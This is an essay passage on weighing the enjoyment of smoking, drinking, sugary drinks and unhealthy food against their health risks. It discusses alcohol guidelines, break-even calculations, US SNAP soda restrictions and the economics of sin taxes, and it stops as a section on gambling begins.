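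Grill and Voigt argue that smoking could be good for some people on balance, depending mainly on how much they smoke. Lifelong heavy smokers have up to a 25% chance of developing lung cancer, compared with 0.2% to 1% for people who have never smoked, and the pleasure seems unlikely to make up for that. But men who smoke one to four cigarettes a day have about three times the risk of men who have never smoked, and women who smoke that much have five times the risk of women who have never smoked. Since these are multiples of a very small number, the risk is still fairly low. People who quit before they are thirty avoid almost all of the increased risk of early death. Grill and Voigt conclude that such risks might be acceptable to someone who enjoys smoking.

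This is fair to a student who smokes at parties for a few years. It is less convincing for someone who smokes lightly all her life, because lung cancer causes less than half of smokers' excess deaths. Grill and Voigt themselves report that the risk of ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, is similar in light and heavy smokers. The woman who smokes one cigarette every evening is probably not dependent, so her purchases are better evidence of enjoyment than those of someone who smokes twenty a day. But many people would assume that one cigarette does about a twentieth of the harm of a pack. If she does too, her purchases show that she enjoys smoking, but not that she would think the enjoyment worth the risk to her heart if she knew how large that risk was.

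## Alcohol guidelines: what "no safe level" leaves out

Light drinkers are much like the woman who smokes one cigarette every evening. Few of them are dependent, so what they buy is fair evidence of what they enjoy, but they still have to decide whether the enjoyment is worth the risk. Governments publish drinking guidelines to help them decide. Over the past decade, scientists and officials have increasingly described the risk as "no safe level", and some suggest that people should not drink at all. Whether people should drink also depends on how much they value drinking, which the phrase leaves out.

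### Four rounds of advice, 2016 to 2026

In January 2016 the chief medical officers of the United Kingdom advised men and women to drink no more than 14 units a week, or about seven standard glasses of wine. Their announcement, *Drinking any alcohol raises risk of cancer, warn UK Chief Medical Officers* (2016), stated that cancer risk starts at any level of regular drinking. In the final version of the guidelines that August, the UK Chief Medical Officers (2016) acknowledged that alcohol is part of many people's social lives. They wrote that they wanted people to make informed choices and did not mean to stop anyone who wanted to drink.

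Sally Davies, the chief medical officer for England, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the limit was advice, not an instruction. She said that when she reached for a glass of wine, she asked herself whether she wanted the wine or wanted "to raise my risk of breast cancer", and she hoped other people would do the same. Parts of the press attacked her as a nanny. That December she admitted she could have framed the remark better and said she enjoyed a glass of wine too, according to the BBC's *Health chief's alcohol advice 'could have been better'*.

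Her question treats the wine and the risk as alternatives, although the same glass brings both. A better question is whether the wine is worth the risk, which a woman can't answer without knowing how large the risk is. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, complained in the Open University's *What do safe drinking guidelines mean?* (2016) that neither the press release nor the summary gave the effects of drinking more. The official publicity simply told men that they "should not" exceed 14 units. He thought officials should inform people and tell them what to do in separate announcements, because the two aims conflict.

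In August 2018 *The Lancet* published *Alcohol use and burden for 195 countries and territories, 1990–2016*, a very large analysis of alcohol and disease. It concluded that "the safest level of drinking is none", called for policies to reduce how much whole populations drink, and urged public health bodies to consider recommending abstention. A 2022 follow-up, *Population-level risks of alcohol consumption by amount, geography, age, sex, and year*, was more qualified. Small amounts of alcohol might lower the risk of some diseases and raise the risk of others, so the overall effect depends partly on which diseases are common at a person's age and in their region.

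Canada's 2023 guidance treated anything over two standard drinks a week as increasing a person's risk. James Nicholls and Geoffrey Hunt note in *Taking pleasure seriously* (2025) that even the BBC called this "drastic". They think many drinkers did not take the two-drink limit seriously, given how small the avoided risks were. According to the trade magazine The Drinks Business, Spiegelhalter called the limit "completely unnecessary" and warned that people who already drink little may stop trusting officials who tell them to drink even less.

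The United States, by contrast, dropped its numerical limit in January 2026, which had been two drinks a day for men and one for women. *Alcohol, Disease, and the Politics of Health Data*, in the newsletter Statisfied, prints the old and new guidelines together. The main advice is now to "consume less alcohol for better overall health", with warnings for pregnant women, people recovering from alcohol problems and a few other groups. The campaign group Alcohol Justice called the change a double-edged sword, because it fits the view that no level is safe but leaves out a page of explanation, including the link with cancer. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency responsible for Medicare and Medicaid, defended the change by calling alcohol a social lubricant that brings people together. He said that ideally people would not drink, but that there was probably nothing healthier than having a good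 time with friends in a safe way.

The American change gives people less information for weighing their enjoyment of alcohol against the risk, though some might take it as a victory for pleasure. A woman who drinks one glass a week and a man who drinks forty now get the same advice, and neither can tell from it how much risk another glass would add.

### What the latest studies show about light drinking

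Many people used to believe that a daily glass of red wine was good for the heart. In observational studies, light drinkers had less heart disease than people who drank nothing. But light drinkers also tend to be wealthier and eat better, which could explain the difference. In *A clearer picture of drinking and disease* (Laine Perfas, 2026), the researchers Sinclair Carr and Jürgen Rehm describe a newer method, which uses inherited gene variants that lead some people to drink less, whatever their income or diet. If light drinking protected the heart, people with these variants should have different rates of heart disease from people without them, but many of the genetic studies found no association.

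Observational studies still reach different results. *Wine consumption, Mediterranean diet, and cardiovascular risk in two Spanish cohorts* reports that, in a long Spanish trial, people who had between one drink a week and one every other day had a death rate 23% lower than abstainers, after adjustment for other differences. *Running from Death* followed nearly 25,000 healthy adults in Norway and found that abstainers who had taken up moderate drinking had a death rate about 20% higher than the comparison group. People start and stop drinking for many reasons, including changes in their health, so neither result shows what the alcohol itself did.

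One of two large reviews published in June 2026 covered 843 studies and reported the smallest effects that the data supported. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *New global analysis confirms alcohol's complex relationship with health* (2026), even people who drank less than 10 grams of alcohol a day had a higher risk of seven cancers, including breast and bowel cancer. Light drinkers' risk was at least 4.5% lower for type 2 diabetes and at least 6.4% lower for dementia. The researchers found no single threshold that was safe for everyone.

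The Biden administration had commissioned the other review to inform the American guidelines. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration, under pressure from the alcohol industry and a congressional committee, left it out, and that the researchers published it on their own. They found that alcohol had no overall protective effect at any level, though people who had up to seven drinks a week had only minimally higher risks of most conditions, according to the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Research Links Even Low Alcohol Consumption to Cancer, Heart Disease*. According to an extract in Drug Policy Facts' *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Associated With Increased Risk Of Mortality And Morbidity*, the lifetime risk of dying because of alcohol reaches 1 in 1,000 just above seven drinks a week and 1 in 100 above 8.5. For men who have 14 drinks a week, which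 the old guidelines allowed, it is about 1 in 25.

These estimates are less certain than they look. In *Have Another Drink!*, the statistician Nassim Taleb points out that for people over 70 who have seven drinks a week, the range of error runs from a large benefit to a substantial harm. He also objects that the over-70s, whose causes of death are hardest to separate, dominate the results. In his example of men who have 21 drinks a week, the over-70s account for about 40% of the total harm, which is a large share, but most of the harm is still among younger men.

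The British and American estimates, made ten years apart, link nearly the same risk to nearly the same amount of alcohol. The British officials defined low-risk drinking as a less than 1% lifetime chance of dying from an alcohol-related condition, and their 14 units contain 112 grams of alcohol. The American researchers reach 1% at 8.5 of their larger drinks, which contain about 116 grams. Much of the disagreement between guidelines is over how much risk people should accept, which more studies of disease cannot settle.

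### From "no safe level" to "do not drink"

The argument for abstention needs a premise about the value of drinking as well as one about its risks. In full, it might go like this:

1. Any amount of alcohol carries some risk to health.
2. People should not take a risk unless they get something in return that is worth it.
3. Nothing that people get from a drink is worth even the smallest risk.
4. So people should not drink.

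Researchers have studied the first premise extensively, and hardly anyone would dispute the second. The conclusion depends mostly on the third, which people seldom state. Nicholls and Hunt found a temperance campaigner who stated it in 1841. He wrote that people lose nothing by giving up alcohol, and that "there can be no sacrifice, where nothing is sacrificed or lost". They think people who say there is "no safe level" are affirming something similar. This is true of people who infer that everyone should abstain, but not of everyone who uses the phrase. Davies, for example, warned that any regular drinking raises the risk of cancer, but still drank wine.

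There are two ways to defend the third premise. The first is to claim that enjoyment has no value, which means accepting the unattractive views of the Stoics or of a very strict Aristotelian. The second is to grant that enjoyment has value but claim that no amount of it can outweigh even the smallest loss of health. Few people live by that rule, which would forbid skiing, driving to a concert, and perhaps eating dessert.

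Spiegelhalter made this point in reply to the 2018 study. He wrote in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic analysis of the health impacts of alcohol* that no level of driving is safe, yet governments do not tell people to stop driving. He added that "there is no safe level of living, but nobody would recommend abstention". People drive for pleasure as well as for practical reasons, and nobody thinks they need a medical reason to drive to the beach, so the comparison still applies if drinking is only pleasant.

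The comparison shows only that someone has to weigh the pleasure of drinking against the risk, not that drinking is worth it. For someone who drinks only for their health, "no safe level" is a good reason to abstain. A man who dislikes wine but drinks a glass every night for his heart has no reason to continue once he learns that it probably doesn't help.

### How much a drink would have to be worth

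Spiegelhalter also calculated the size of the risk, and FlowingData's *Weighing the risk of moderate alcohol consumption* (2018) quotes his figures. Of every 100,000 people who don't drink, 914 develop a serious condition that alcohol can cause each year, compared with 918 of every 100,000 who have one drink a day. The difference is 4 in 100,000, so 25,000 people would have to have a drink a day for a year for one of them to have an extra health problem. Together they would drink the equivalent of 400,000 bottles of gin. At two drinks a day, there would be one extra health problem for every 1,600 people, who would together drink the equivalent of 50,000 bottles.

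From these figures one can calculate the number of drinks per extra problem:

- one drink a day: 25,000 × 365 = about 9.1 million drinks
- two drinks a day: 1,600 × 2 × 365 = about 1.2 million drinks

If avoiding one of these problems is worth $1 million, dividing by the number of drinks gives the value of the enjoyment each drink must provide for the drinker to break even. The $1 million is only an illustration, since the problems range from treatable illnesses to fatal ones, so the table also gives results for $10 million, which might be suitable if every problem were a death.

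| | Drinks per extra problem | Break-even at $1 million | Break-even at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drink a day | 9.1 million | $0.11 | $1.10 |
| Two drinks a day, average | 1.2 million | $0.86 | $8.56 |
| The second daily drink alone | 0.6 million | $1.60 | $16.03 |

The last row matters most to someone deciding whether to have a second drink. Two drinks a day cause about 62 extra problems a year per 100,000 people, and the first drink accounts for only 4 of them. The second therefore adds nearly fifteen times as much risk as the first. Spiegelhalter described the harm from two drinks a day as very low, but his figures support having one much more strongly than having two.

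The drink must be worth this much more than its price plus the value of whatever the drinker would have enjoyed instead. Each drink contains only 10 grams of alcohol, the amount in about 100 millilitres of wine, and many people pour more than that at home. Even so, most people who look forward to a glass of wine with dinner would probably value it at well over 11 cents more than a glass of water.

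The figures are for a single year, which makes the risks look smaller than they would over a lifetime. If the rates stayed the same for fifty years, about 1 in 500 people who had one drink a day would have an extra health problem, and about 1 in 32 of those who had two.

### Heavy drinking, dependence and harm to others

The calculation is for someone who drinks the same small amount every day, but many people do not drink like that. Someone who has seven drinks on a Saturday night has a much more dangerous evening than someone who has one with each dinner, though their weekly totals are the same. Citing the American study, Statisfied reports that each rise of 0.02 percentage points in blood alcohol, roughly the effect of one drink, increases the odds of a fatal crash by 74%.

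In *Othering, Stigma, and Normalization* (2025), the philosopher Mary Jean Walker distinguishes the harms of alcohol that come from addiction, from intoxication (which leads to violence and accidents) and from the slow poisoning of the body. Ethicists have written mostly about addiction, but only about a tenth of heavy drinkers are dependent. For dependent drinkers, as for dependent smokers, buying the product is weak evidence of enjoying it. The other nine tenths may well enjoy most of their drinks and still lose more than they gain, since people can misjudge risk without being addicted.

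The break-even price also leaves out harm to people other than the drinker. Walker cites research that ranks alcohol as the drug that does the most harm to others, and an estimate that it cost Australian society $66.8 billion in 2017–18. A drinker may reasonably accept a small risk of cancer because she enjoys wine, but her enjoyment gives a drunk driver's victim no reason to accept the crash. Someone could therefore reject the case for abstention and still support high taxes on alcohol or early closing times. Poorer people also suffer more harm than richer people who drink the same amount, so a break-even price for the average drinker will be too low for some of them.

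### Nicholls and Hunt on taking pleasure seriously

Nicholls and Hunt accept that alcohol causes all these harms, but they complain that researchers who study drinking say little about why people like it. They searched the journal *Addiction* for articles with "pleasure" in the title and found six, two of which were book reviews. They give three reasons why researchers should pay more attention to the pleasure of drinking.

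One reason to consider pleasure is that experts on drinking should understand it. In surveys, people most often say that they drink because it is fun or exciting, or because it helps them cope. They also like the taste and the rituals that bring a group together. Nicholls and Hunt concentrate on intoxication, since nearly all drinking involves some degree of it, and they think that people partly learn from others how to enjoy it. The enjoyment is still real, just as it is when people learn to enjoy opera.

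Another reason is ethical. Public health experts usually assume that long-term health matters more than short-term pleasure, and Nicholls and Hunt want them to argue for it. Someone who is poor, and whose future is uncertain for reasons unrelated to alcohol, may reasonably care more about short-term pleasure. This is a fair point about what is rational for that person, though it is in tension with the evidence that drinking does poor people more harm. A government that used it as a reason to leave them alone would be ignoring the poverty that made drinking seem worth the risk.

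Their last reason is practical. If health experts never mention pleasure, they leave the subject to the companies that sell alcohol, and drinkers may stop listening to people who don't seem to understand why anyone would want a drink. Nicholls and Hunt admit this is hard to test. Young people in many rich countries are drinking less, so the warnings may have worked on them.

They also want economists to measure the pleasure of alcohol by what people will pay for it. They mention an experiment in which people who had already been drinking were willing to pay more for the next drink. This is doubtful evidence of benefit, because the earlier drinks may have increased the craving or weakened the drinkers' judgement.

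*Addiction* published three commentaries, all broadly friendly. The psychologists James Morris and Emma Davies took up the practical argument in a commentary also called *Taking pleasure seriously* (2025). The more people drink, the more they tend to deny or avoid information about risk. Many heavier drinkers see themselves as responsible drinkers, unlike an imagined alcoholic, and in one experiment people who saw themselves this way intended to drink more after reading about the risks. Morris and Davies fear that "no safe level" makes abstinence look like the only acceptable goal, when cutting down would do many heavy drinkers a lot of good. They still think drinkers have a right to know the risks.

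In their response, *Drinking and pleasure* (2025), Nicholls and Hunt describe the other two commentaries. Amy Pennay and Michael Livingston proposed a large project to bring sociologists and epidemiologists together. Samuel Acuff and Justin Strickland wanted health workers to acknowledge the pleasure of drinking without emphasising it, and to promote pleasures that don't involve alcohol. Nicholls and Hunt found this compromise attractive, but they asked again why intoxication in itself should be an ethical problem, even for a utilitarian, which none of the commentators had explained to their satisfaction.

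Acuff and Strickland's suggestion could let health officials reduce drinking without denying that people enjoy it, an advantage Nicholls and Hunt do not discuss. People give up less by drinking less when their town has good cafés, cheap sports clubs and libraries that stay open late.

### Daube's argument that health brings more enjoyment

The Australian public health expert Mike Daube had offered the kind of justification that Nicholls and Hunt ask for, arguing that pleasure itself could justify policies to reduce drinking. Healthy people are better able to enjoy life, he wrote, and "the longer one lives, the more opportunities one has to derive enjoyment". His chapter appeared in *Alcohol and Pleasure* (1999). According to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*, the book began at a board meeting of the International Center for Alcohol Policies, whose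 series mixed academic authors with contributors from the alcohol industry.

Nicholls and Hunt reply that healthy living and a happy life do not always go together, which they call the "Keith Richards" problem. They add that a longer life brings more opportunities for pain and disappointment. These replies are rather weak, because Daube's claim only has to be true of most people, and most people's extra years are worth having.

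More seriously, Daube's argument requires him to give up the premise that enjoyment counts for nothing. If health matters because healthy people enjoy more, then the enjoyment of a drink counts too, and whether to drink depends on whether that enjoyment outweighs the expected loss. Suppose that a death caused by alcohol shortens life by fifteen years, and that people drink for fifty years. At seven drinks a week, the American estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk means an expected loss of about five and a half days, spread over some 18,000 drinks. Counting only waking hours, that is 17 seconds per drink, so a glass of wine makes up for the loss if it adds as much enjoyment as 17 seconds of ordinary life.

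At fourteen drinks a week, the expected loss is about seven months of life, nearly all of it from the second daily drink. To be worth it, each second drink must add as much enjoyment as eleven minutes of ordinary life. Some would, especially in good company, but a second glass in front of the television might not. This calculation leaves out hangovers and the illness before death, both of which strengthen Daube's case. He is probably right about heavy drinkers and may be right about many people who have two drinks a day, but he has no case against one small glass unless it leads to more.

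### Whether sociability has to be healthy

Oz defended drinking by saying that a good time with friends was healthy, while Spiegelhalter argued that it was worth a small risk to health. Spiegelhalter has sometimes made an argument similar to Oz's, complaining that people overlook alcohol's effect on mental health, and Statisfied counts stress relief as a health benefit that researchers have neglected.

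Taken literally, this means that alcohol helps people make and keep friends, who in turn keep them well. That could be true, but it would be hard to establish, because researchers would have to separate the effect of the alcohol from that of the company. Davies told the MPs that two thirds of people drink at home, where they may have no company. People who drink together might have just as good a time over coffee if they all switched, much as the students in the social media study would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. Some of Walker's interviewees, who worked in alcohol policy or research, raised social pressure to drink as an ethical problem in its own right.

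Defending evenings in the pub as literally healthy also concedes too much, because it accepts that only health counts and values friendship only as a form of health. Suppose researchers established that these evenings did nothing for anyone's blood pressure, mood disorders or length of life. On Oz's argument, the evenings would then have lost their justification, as the nightly glass of wine did for the man who drank it for his heart. Hardly anyone who enjoys the pub would agree. They go to see their friends, and on any of the main theories of well-being that can be good for them whether or not it makes them live longer.

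Perhaps Oz was using "healthy" loosely, to mean good for people. The World Health Organization's constitution also defines health broadly, as complete physical, mental and social well-being. A cheerful evening is part of health in that sense, which makes Oz right almost by definition. But in that sense nobody has shown that there is no safe level of alcohol for health, because the studies behind that phrase counted cancers, strokes and injuries but not cheerful evenings. Either meaning of health is reasonable, but studies that use the narrow one can't establish whether alcohol is good or bad for health in the broad one.

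Nicholls and Hunt avoid the problem by saying that risky pleasures may strengthen social bonds, create new experiences, "or simply feel good". The last of these needs no medical support, and it applies even to someone who drinks a glass of good wine alone and gets no social or health benefit from it.

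## Sugary drinks and unhealthy food: values other than health, and the case for taxes

Barnhill, King and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Value of Unhealthy Eating and the Ethics of Healthy Eating Policies* that unhealthy eating can be valuable to individuals and groups, even though it is bad for them insofar as it is unhealthy. Food gives pleasure and comfort, brings people together, and can express a culture or a person's sense of who they are. Some of these benefits are easy to get from healthier food. A child who likes sweet things may be nearly as happy with a peach, but a family that has made the same fried dish every New Year for three generations can't get the same value from a salad.

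Barnhill and Bonotti (2022), in *Healthy Eating Policy and Political Philosophy*, give an example from the sociologist Priya Fielding-Singh. A mother has recently refused her teenager a phone, new shoes and money for a school trip because she could not afford them. When the teenager asks for a bag of Cheetos at the grocery store, the mother says yes. The snack pleases the teenager, and being able to buy it gives the mother a "sense of worth and competence". An economist who asked only how much the teenager liked the taste would miss this benefit to the mother. In another of their examples, a tired parent heats up a frozen pizza to have time to help the children with their homework.

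Barnhill and Bonotti conclude that health officials should not assume that an unhealthy diet is a mistake. They also think that many people's diets undermine their own goals, and that eating better would leave many people better off by their own standards. Even when pizza is the best choice available, a government might improve the options, for instance by subsidising healthy meals that are just as quick.

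### What the question of paternalism misses

Critics of food policies usually ask whether the policies are paternalistic, and therefore whether people chose their food freely and knew what was in it. If they did not, a soft paternalist does not object to intervening. In *The Value of Unhealthy Eating and the Limits of Paternalism*, Barnhill, King and colleagues argue that informed and voluntary choice is the wrong ideal for eating, and that it is more useful to ask what the food is worth to people.

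Suppose a man cooks his late mother's fried chicken every Sunday and has never thought about the salt. His choice is poorly informed, but he enjoys the chicken, and it reminds him of her. A policy that ended these dinners would deprive him of both the pleasure and the reminder, even if it were justified and he came to agree with it once he knew the risk to his heart. Showing that his choice was poorly informed would answer the objection that the policy is paternalistic, but it would not account for this loss.

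Barnhill and colleagues conclude that governments can start by discouraging unhealthy eating that has little value. Governments can also try to make food healthier while keeping what people value about it, as a baker does by gradually reducing the salt in bread. Cases where neither is possible are difficult.

New York City's attempt to limit large sugary drinks does fairly well by this standard. In September 2012 the city's Board of Health, with Mayor Michael Bloomberg's support, voted to stop restaurants, cinemas and stadiums from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces (about half a litre). The rule would still have let customers buy two. A judge blocked it the day before it was due to take effect in March 2013, and in 2014 the state's highest court held that the board had exceeded its powers.

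Someone who finishes a 32-ounce cola mainly because it is in front of them loses very little by stopping at 16 ounces. People who want the rest can get it with some trouble and expense. Two friends who like to share a giant cup at the cinema lose a little more, whether or not they know how much sugar is in it.

### Buying soda with food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, gives poorer Americans money for food on a special debit card. In the 2024 fiscal year, it paid more than 40 million people an average of $187 a month each, according to *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas, 2026). Before 2025, several states, and New York City under Mayor Bloomberg, asked to exclude sugary drinks. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme, refused every request, partly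 because it feared stigmatising recipients, according to *States' SNAP Food Choice Restrictions* (Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton, 2026), an analysis for an anti-hunger group.

The second Trump administration invited states to apply. Nebraska won the first approval in May 2025, and the first restrictions began in five states on 1 January 2026. According to USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*, the department had approved restrictions in 23 states by mid-November, and they were due to have started in 12 of the 18 states whose approvals still stood. A federal court had struck down the other five approvals in June because the states were trying to exempt soda and candy from the legal definition of food (Grocery Dive, 2026). The court ruled on the department's powers and did not settle the ethical question. The department has since approved a new restriction for Nebraska, and on 1 December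 the lawyers who had won in June asked the court to block it (Sanders, 2026, *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States*).

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas compared household purchases in the first ten states with these rules to purchases elsewhere, and found that SNAP households bought about 13% less soda, a drop of 24 ounces, or two cans, a month. Under the textbook theory of demand, most of these households should have bought as much soda as before, because more than 80% of SNAP households spend more on eligible food than they receive in benefits and could use cash for the soda. Yet the households that could most easily have paid cash cut back by more, about 40 ounces a month. The researchers think this is most likely because people keep benefits in a separate mental account, and the rule changed their idea of what the money was for.

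This makes the lost enjoyment hard to estimate. The households may have given up two cans they hardly cared about and become slightly healthier. Or the rule may have made them ashamed of buying soda, in which case they may also get less pleasure from the cans they still buy. The sales figures would be the same in both cases.

### Contempt for what poorer people enjoy

Many opponents of the restrictions object more to the insult than to the loss of soda. The campaign group Nebraska Appleseed complained that the approval "strips dignity of SNAP participants". Barnhill had analysed this kind of complaint in a 2013 essay for the Hastings Center, *Bloomberg, Nannying, and the Symbolic Value of Food Choice*. Adults normally choose their own food, and food is one of the first things children learn to choose. When a government denies some adults a choice that others have, it seems to imply that those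 adults can't be trusted with it.

The objection is stronger against restricting what people can buy with food benefits than against New York's limit on cup sizes, which applied to everyone. SNAP households spend about 5% of their food budget on soft drinks, about the same as other households. The government also doesn't check what retired people buy with their Social Security payments.

Barnhill replies that a restriction can instead send the message that the choice is not worth having. Sugary drinks have no nutritional value and do harm at the rate Americans drink them, so they do not belong in a nutrition programme. Barnhill thought this the better interpretation of Bloomberg's policies, though many people took the less charitable one. State officials now say much the same. Chrisinger's *Characteristics of state waivers to establish nutritional restrictions* (2025) reports that nine states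 defended their plans by appealing to the intended purpose of SNAP. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, wrote after the June ruling that "Taxpayers shouldn't subsidize junk food and drinks at the expense of American health".

If the message is that soda is worth nothing to anyone, it conflicts with the account that Barnhill and colleagues published a year after the essay, and with the story of the mother and the Cheetos. The narrower claim, that soda is outside the purpose of a nutrition programme, is compatible with both. A programme can exclude soda for that reason without showing contempt for people who drink it, just as a public library can decline to lend video games without despising people who play them.

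But the narrower claim is believable only if the rules follow nutrition, and many follow it poorly. The first ten states all restricted both diet and sugary soda. Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton found that states often allow products with more sugar if they meet a technical condition, such as not being fizzy. Fowler (2026), in *SNAP Advocates Seek to Prevent Re-Approval of Unlawful SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*, a statement for the lawyers opposing the rules, adds that the restrictions have hurt people who use particular drinks to manage diabetes. A woman who is allowed to buy a very sweet non-fizzy drink but not a diet cola has some reason to doubt that the rule is about her health.

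### People who eat more than they want to

A tax on sugary drinks applies to every buyer, rich or poor, so it singles nobody out. People can still buy as much as they like, but they pay more. The usual argument for such taxes is that unhealthy consumption harms others, for instance by raising the cost of health insurance. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (2005), O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that a tax could be justified even if nobody else were affected, because some people eat more unhealthy food than they want to.

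Their example is a bag of potato chips that costs p, gives immediate pleasure worth v, and later causes harm worth c. The argument has four steps.

1. The bag is worth buying if v > c + p.
2. Like Gruber and Köszegi's smokers, a person with a self-control problem multiplies later costs by β, which is less than 1. The price is among the later costs, because the money would have bought something else later. So she buys if v > β(c + p).
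3. If v lies between β(c + p) and c + p, she buys a bag that she would have decided against the day before.
4. A tax of t changes her test to v > β(c + p + t). She chooses exactly as she would wish if t = (1 − β)(c + p)/β.

Suppose the price and the later harm are $1 each and β is 0.8. She should buy only bags that give her more than $2 of pleasure, but she buys any that give her more than $1.60. A tax of 50 cents would correct this completely.

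A man who likes chips just as much and has perfect self-control can, like an unbiased smoker, only lose enjoyment from a tax. In this example, each of them gets ten chances a year to buy a bag worth between $2.00 and $2.10, ten more to buy one worth between $2.10 and $2.20, and so on in both directions, up to a limit of $3. The table shows the yearly effects, leaving out the tax itself, which the government gives back.

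| Tax per bag | Her gain from overeating less | His loss of enjoyment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $2.88 | $0.50 | +$2.38 |
| 20 cents | $5.12 | $2.00 | +$3.12 |
| 50 cents | $8.00 | $12.50 | −$4.50 |

A small tax does much more good than harm, because the first bags he gives up were barely worth buying, while the first ones she gives up cost her 40 cents more than they were worth. As the tax rises, he gives up bags he would have enjoyed more, and she has fewer mistakes left to correct. The best tax for the two together is about 20 cents, less than half of what would be best for her alone, and the whole difference is due to the enjoyment he would lose.

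He might even end up better off. With a tax of 20 cents a bag, she still buys 124 bags a year and pays $24.80 in tax, while he buys 80 and pays $16. If the government returns $20.40 to each of them, he gets back $4.40 more than he paid, which more than makes up for the $2 of enjoyment he lost. She gets back $4.40 less than she paid but is still 72 cents better off. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a tax can sometimes help everybody in this way, but only if people get the money back.

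They also suggest selling licences that exempt the holder from the tax in future. People planning ahead give later harms their proper weight, so someone who expects to eat too many chips would not want a licence. If everyone knew exactly how much they would enjoy chips later, a one-cent licence would let those who should eat them avoid the tax. But people who buy a licence while craving chips may expect to want them more often than they will.

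### The best tax on soda

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimate that taxes on sugary drinks make Americans better off, and that the best national rate may be higher than one cent per ounce, the rate in most American cities that tax these drinks. The estimates are based on their paper *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), which also addresses the complaint that these taxes fall hardest on the poor.

To measure bias, Allcott and colleagues surveyed households whose grocery purchases a market research company was already recording. They tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They also asked how much people liked the drinks, to distinguish bias from a strong taste for them. Among otherwise similar households, those with less knowledge and self-control bought more sugary drinks. The researchers predicted that people would buy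 roughly a third less if they knew as much as a dietitian and had no trouble with self-control.

The last step is to express this in money. If an ounce costs 4 cents, and raising the price by 1 cent would also reduce purchases by a third, then the bias is 1 cent per ounce.

Like Cutler's comparison of smokers with college graduates, this method depends on a good benchmark. People may learn about nutrition because they already care more about health than others do. And a woman who says she drinks more cola than she should may be repeating what other people have told her, without wanting to drink less herself.

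For the tax itself, a simplified version of their reasoning gives a short formula. It assumes that every household cuts back by the same number of ounces, m, for each extra cent on the price, and that the government returns the revenue equally:

t = e + average of (g × b) − Cov(g, s)/m

Here e is the harm that an ounce does to other people, mainly through medical bills that insurers and taxpayers pay. The bias is b, as in the model of tobacco taxes, and s is the number of ounces a household buys. The weight g is how much a cent matters to the household, which averages 1 and is higher for the poor. If poorer households buy more soda, the covariance Cov(g, s) is positive, and the last term lowers the tax to allow for the money the tax takes from them.

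An unbiased household has a b of zero. When the tax makes it buy less, it only loses enjoyment, like the man with the chips. The more of these households there are, the lower the average bias and the lower the best tax.

Suppose the poorer half of households buy 120 ounces a week each and the richer half buy 80. A cent counts for 1.2 in a poorer household and 0.8 in a richer one. Each ounce does 0.8 cents of harm to others, and the average bias is 1 cent. Each extra cent on the price reduces a household's purchases by 25 ounces, except in the last row.

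| Assumption | Best tax per ounce |
|---|---|
| A cent counts the same for everyone | 1.80 cents |
| A cent counts for more among the poor, and all have a bias of 1 cent | 1.64 cents |
| The same, but the poor have a bias of 2 cents and the rich have none | 1.84 cents |
| All have a bias of 1 cent, but each extra cent reduces purchases by only 5 ounces | 1.00 cent |

Concern for the poor lowers the tax in the second row but raises it in the third, because there poorer households get all of the benefit from drinking less. In the last row, people still buy nearly as much as before, so the tax mostly takes their money and does little for their health.

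In the real data, poorer households bought more sugary drinks and also appeared to be more biased. Allcott and colleagues calculated that the best national tax would be between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce, or about 12 to 25 cents on a can. The best tax for a single city could be as much as 60% lower, because people can shop outside the city.

These are averages, and a poor man who has no bias and likes cola very much may still be worse off under the tax. He pays more, drinks less of something he was right to enjoy, and gets his money back only if the government spends the revenue on people like him. His willingness to pay also understates what cola is worth to him because, like a poor smoker, he has less money to spend. Giving more weight to the poor corrects for this only roughly. The calculation also ignores whether the policy insults people, though this matters less for a tax that everyone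 pays than for a rule about benefits.

### Barnhill and Bonotti's test

Barnhill and Bonotti's own test does allow for it. They start from John Rawls's idea that reasonable people will always disagree about what makes a life good, so a government that respects them as equals must justify its laws by public reasons. They count a reason as public if it rests on standards that people widely share, even if people disagree about what follows from them. These standards include ordinary scientific methods for questions of fact, and basic liberties, equality of opportunity and the common good for moral questions.

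Someone applying the test to a health policy would:

1. identify its aims and explain which shared values they serve
2. identify its good and bad effects, including social and psychological ones, and explain which shared values those help or hinder
3. ask whether the policy strikes a reasonable balance between the values
4. consider how other people would answer the same questions.

A mayor could not defend a soda tax by calling soda vulgar, and an opponent could not treat consumers' freedom as overriding everything else. Barnhill and Bonotti give the example of excluding sugary drinks from food benefits. The case for this is that better health gives recipients more opportunities and the programme becomes more efficient. The case against is that it micromanages poorer people's choices and singles them out for this kind of control, which undermines equal self-respect.

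The most serious problem with the test is that it gives no way to weigh these considerations. Both sets of reasons are public, so Rollins and the lawyers suing her department could each work through the questions honestly and keep their opinions. Imagining how other people would answer may reveal a burden that an official had overlooked, but not how much that burden matters. Barnhill and Bonotti could reply that a policy can be legitimate without being the best one, and that elected politicians may choose among reasonable balances. That is a sensible view of legitimacy, but it means a policy can pass the test even if people lose more in enjoyment than they gain in health.

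The test is more useful against badly supported policies, because it requires evidence about side effects as well as benefits. Plata-Nino and Hartline-Grafton found that the states had mostly cited little evidence that their restrictions would improve health, and had made poor plans for testing whether they did. By Barnhill and Bonotti's standards, such a state has not yet justified its restriction, even if the balance of values it had in mind was reasonable.

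## Gambling: enjoyment for many and severe losses for a few

Barnhill and Bonotti's test leaves officials to judge how much one person's enjoyment matters compared with another's harm. Economists at Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the federal government, have twice tried to calculate this for gambling. This means weighing the small benefits to most gamblers, who lose a little money and enjoy themselves, against the harm to the few who lose control and ruin their lives.

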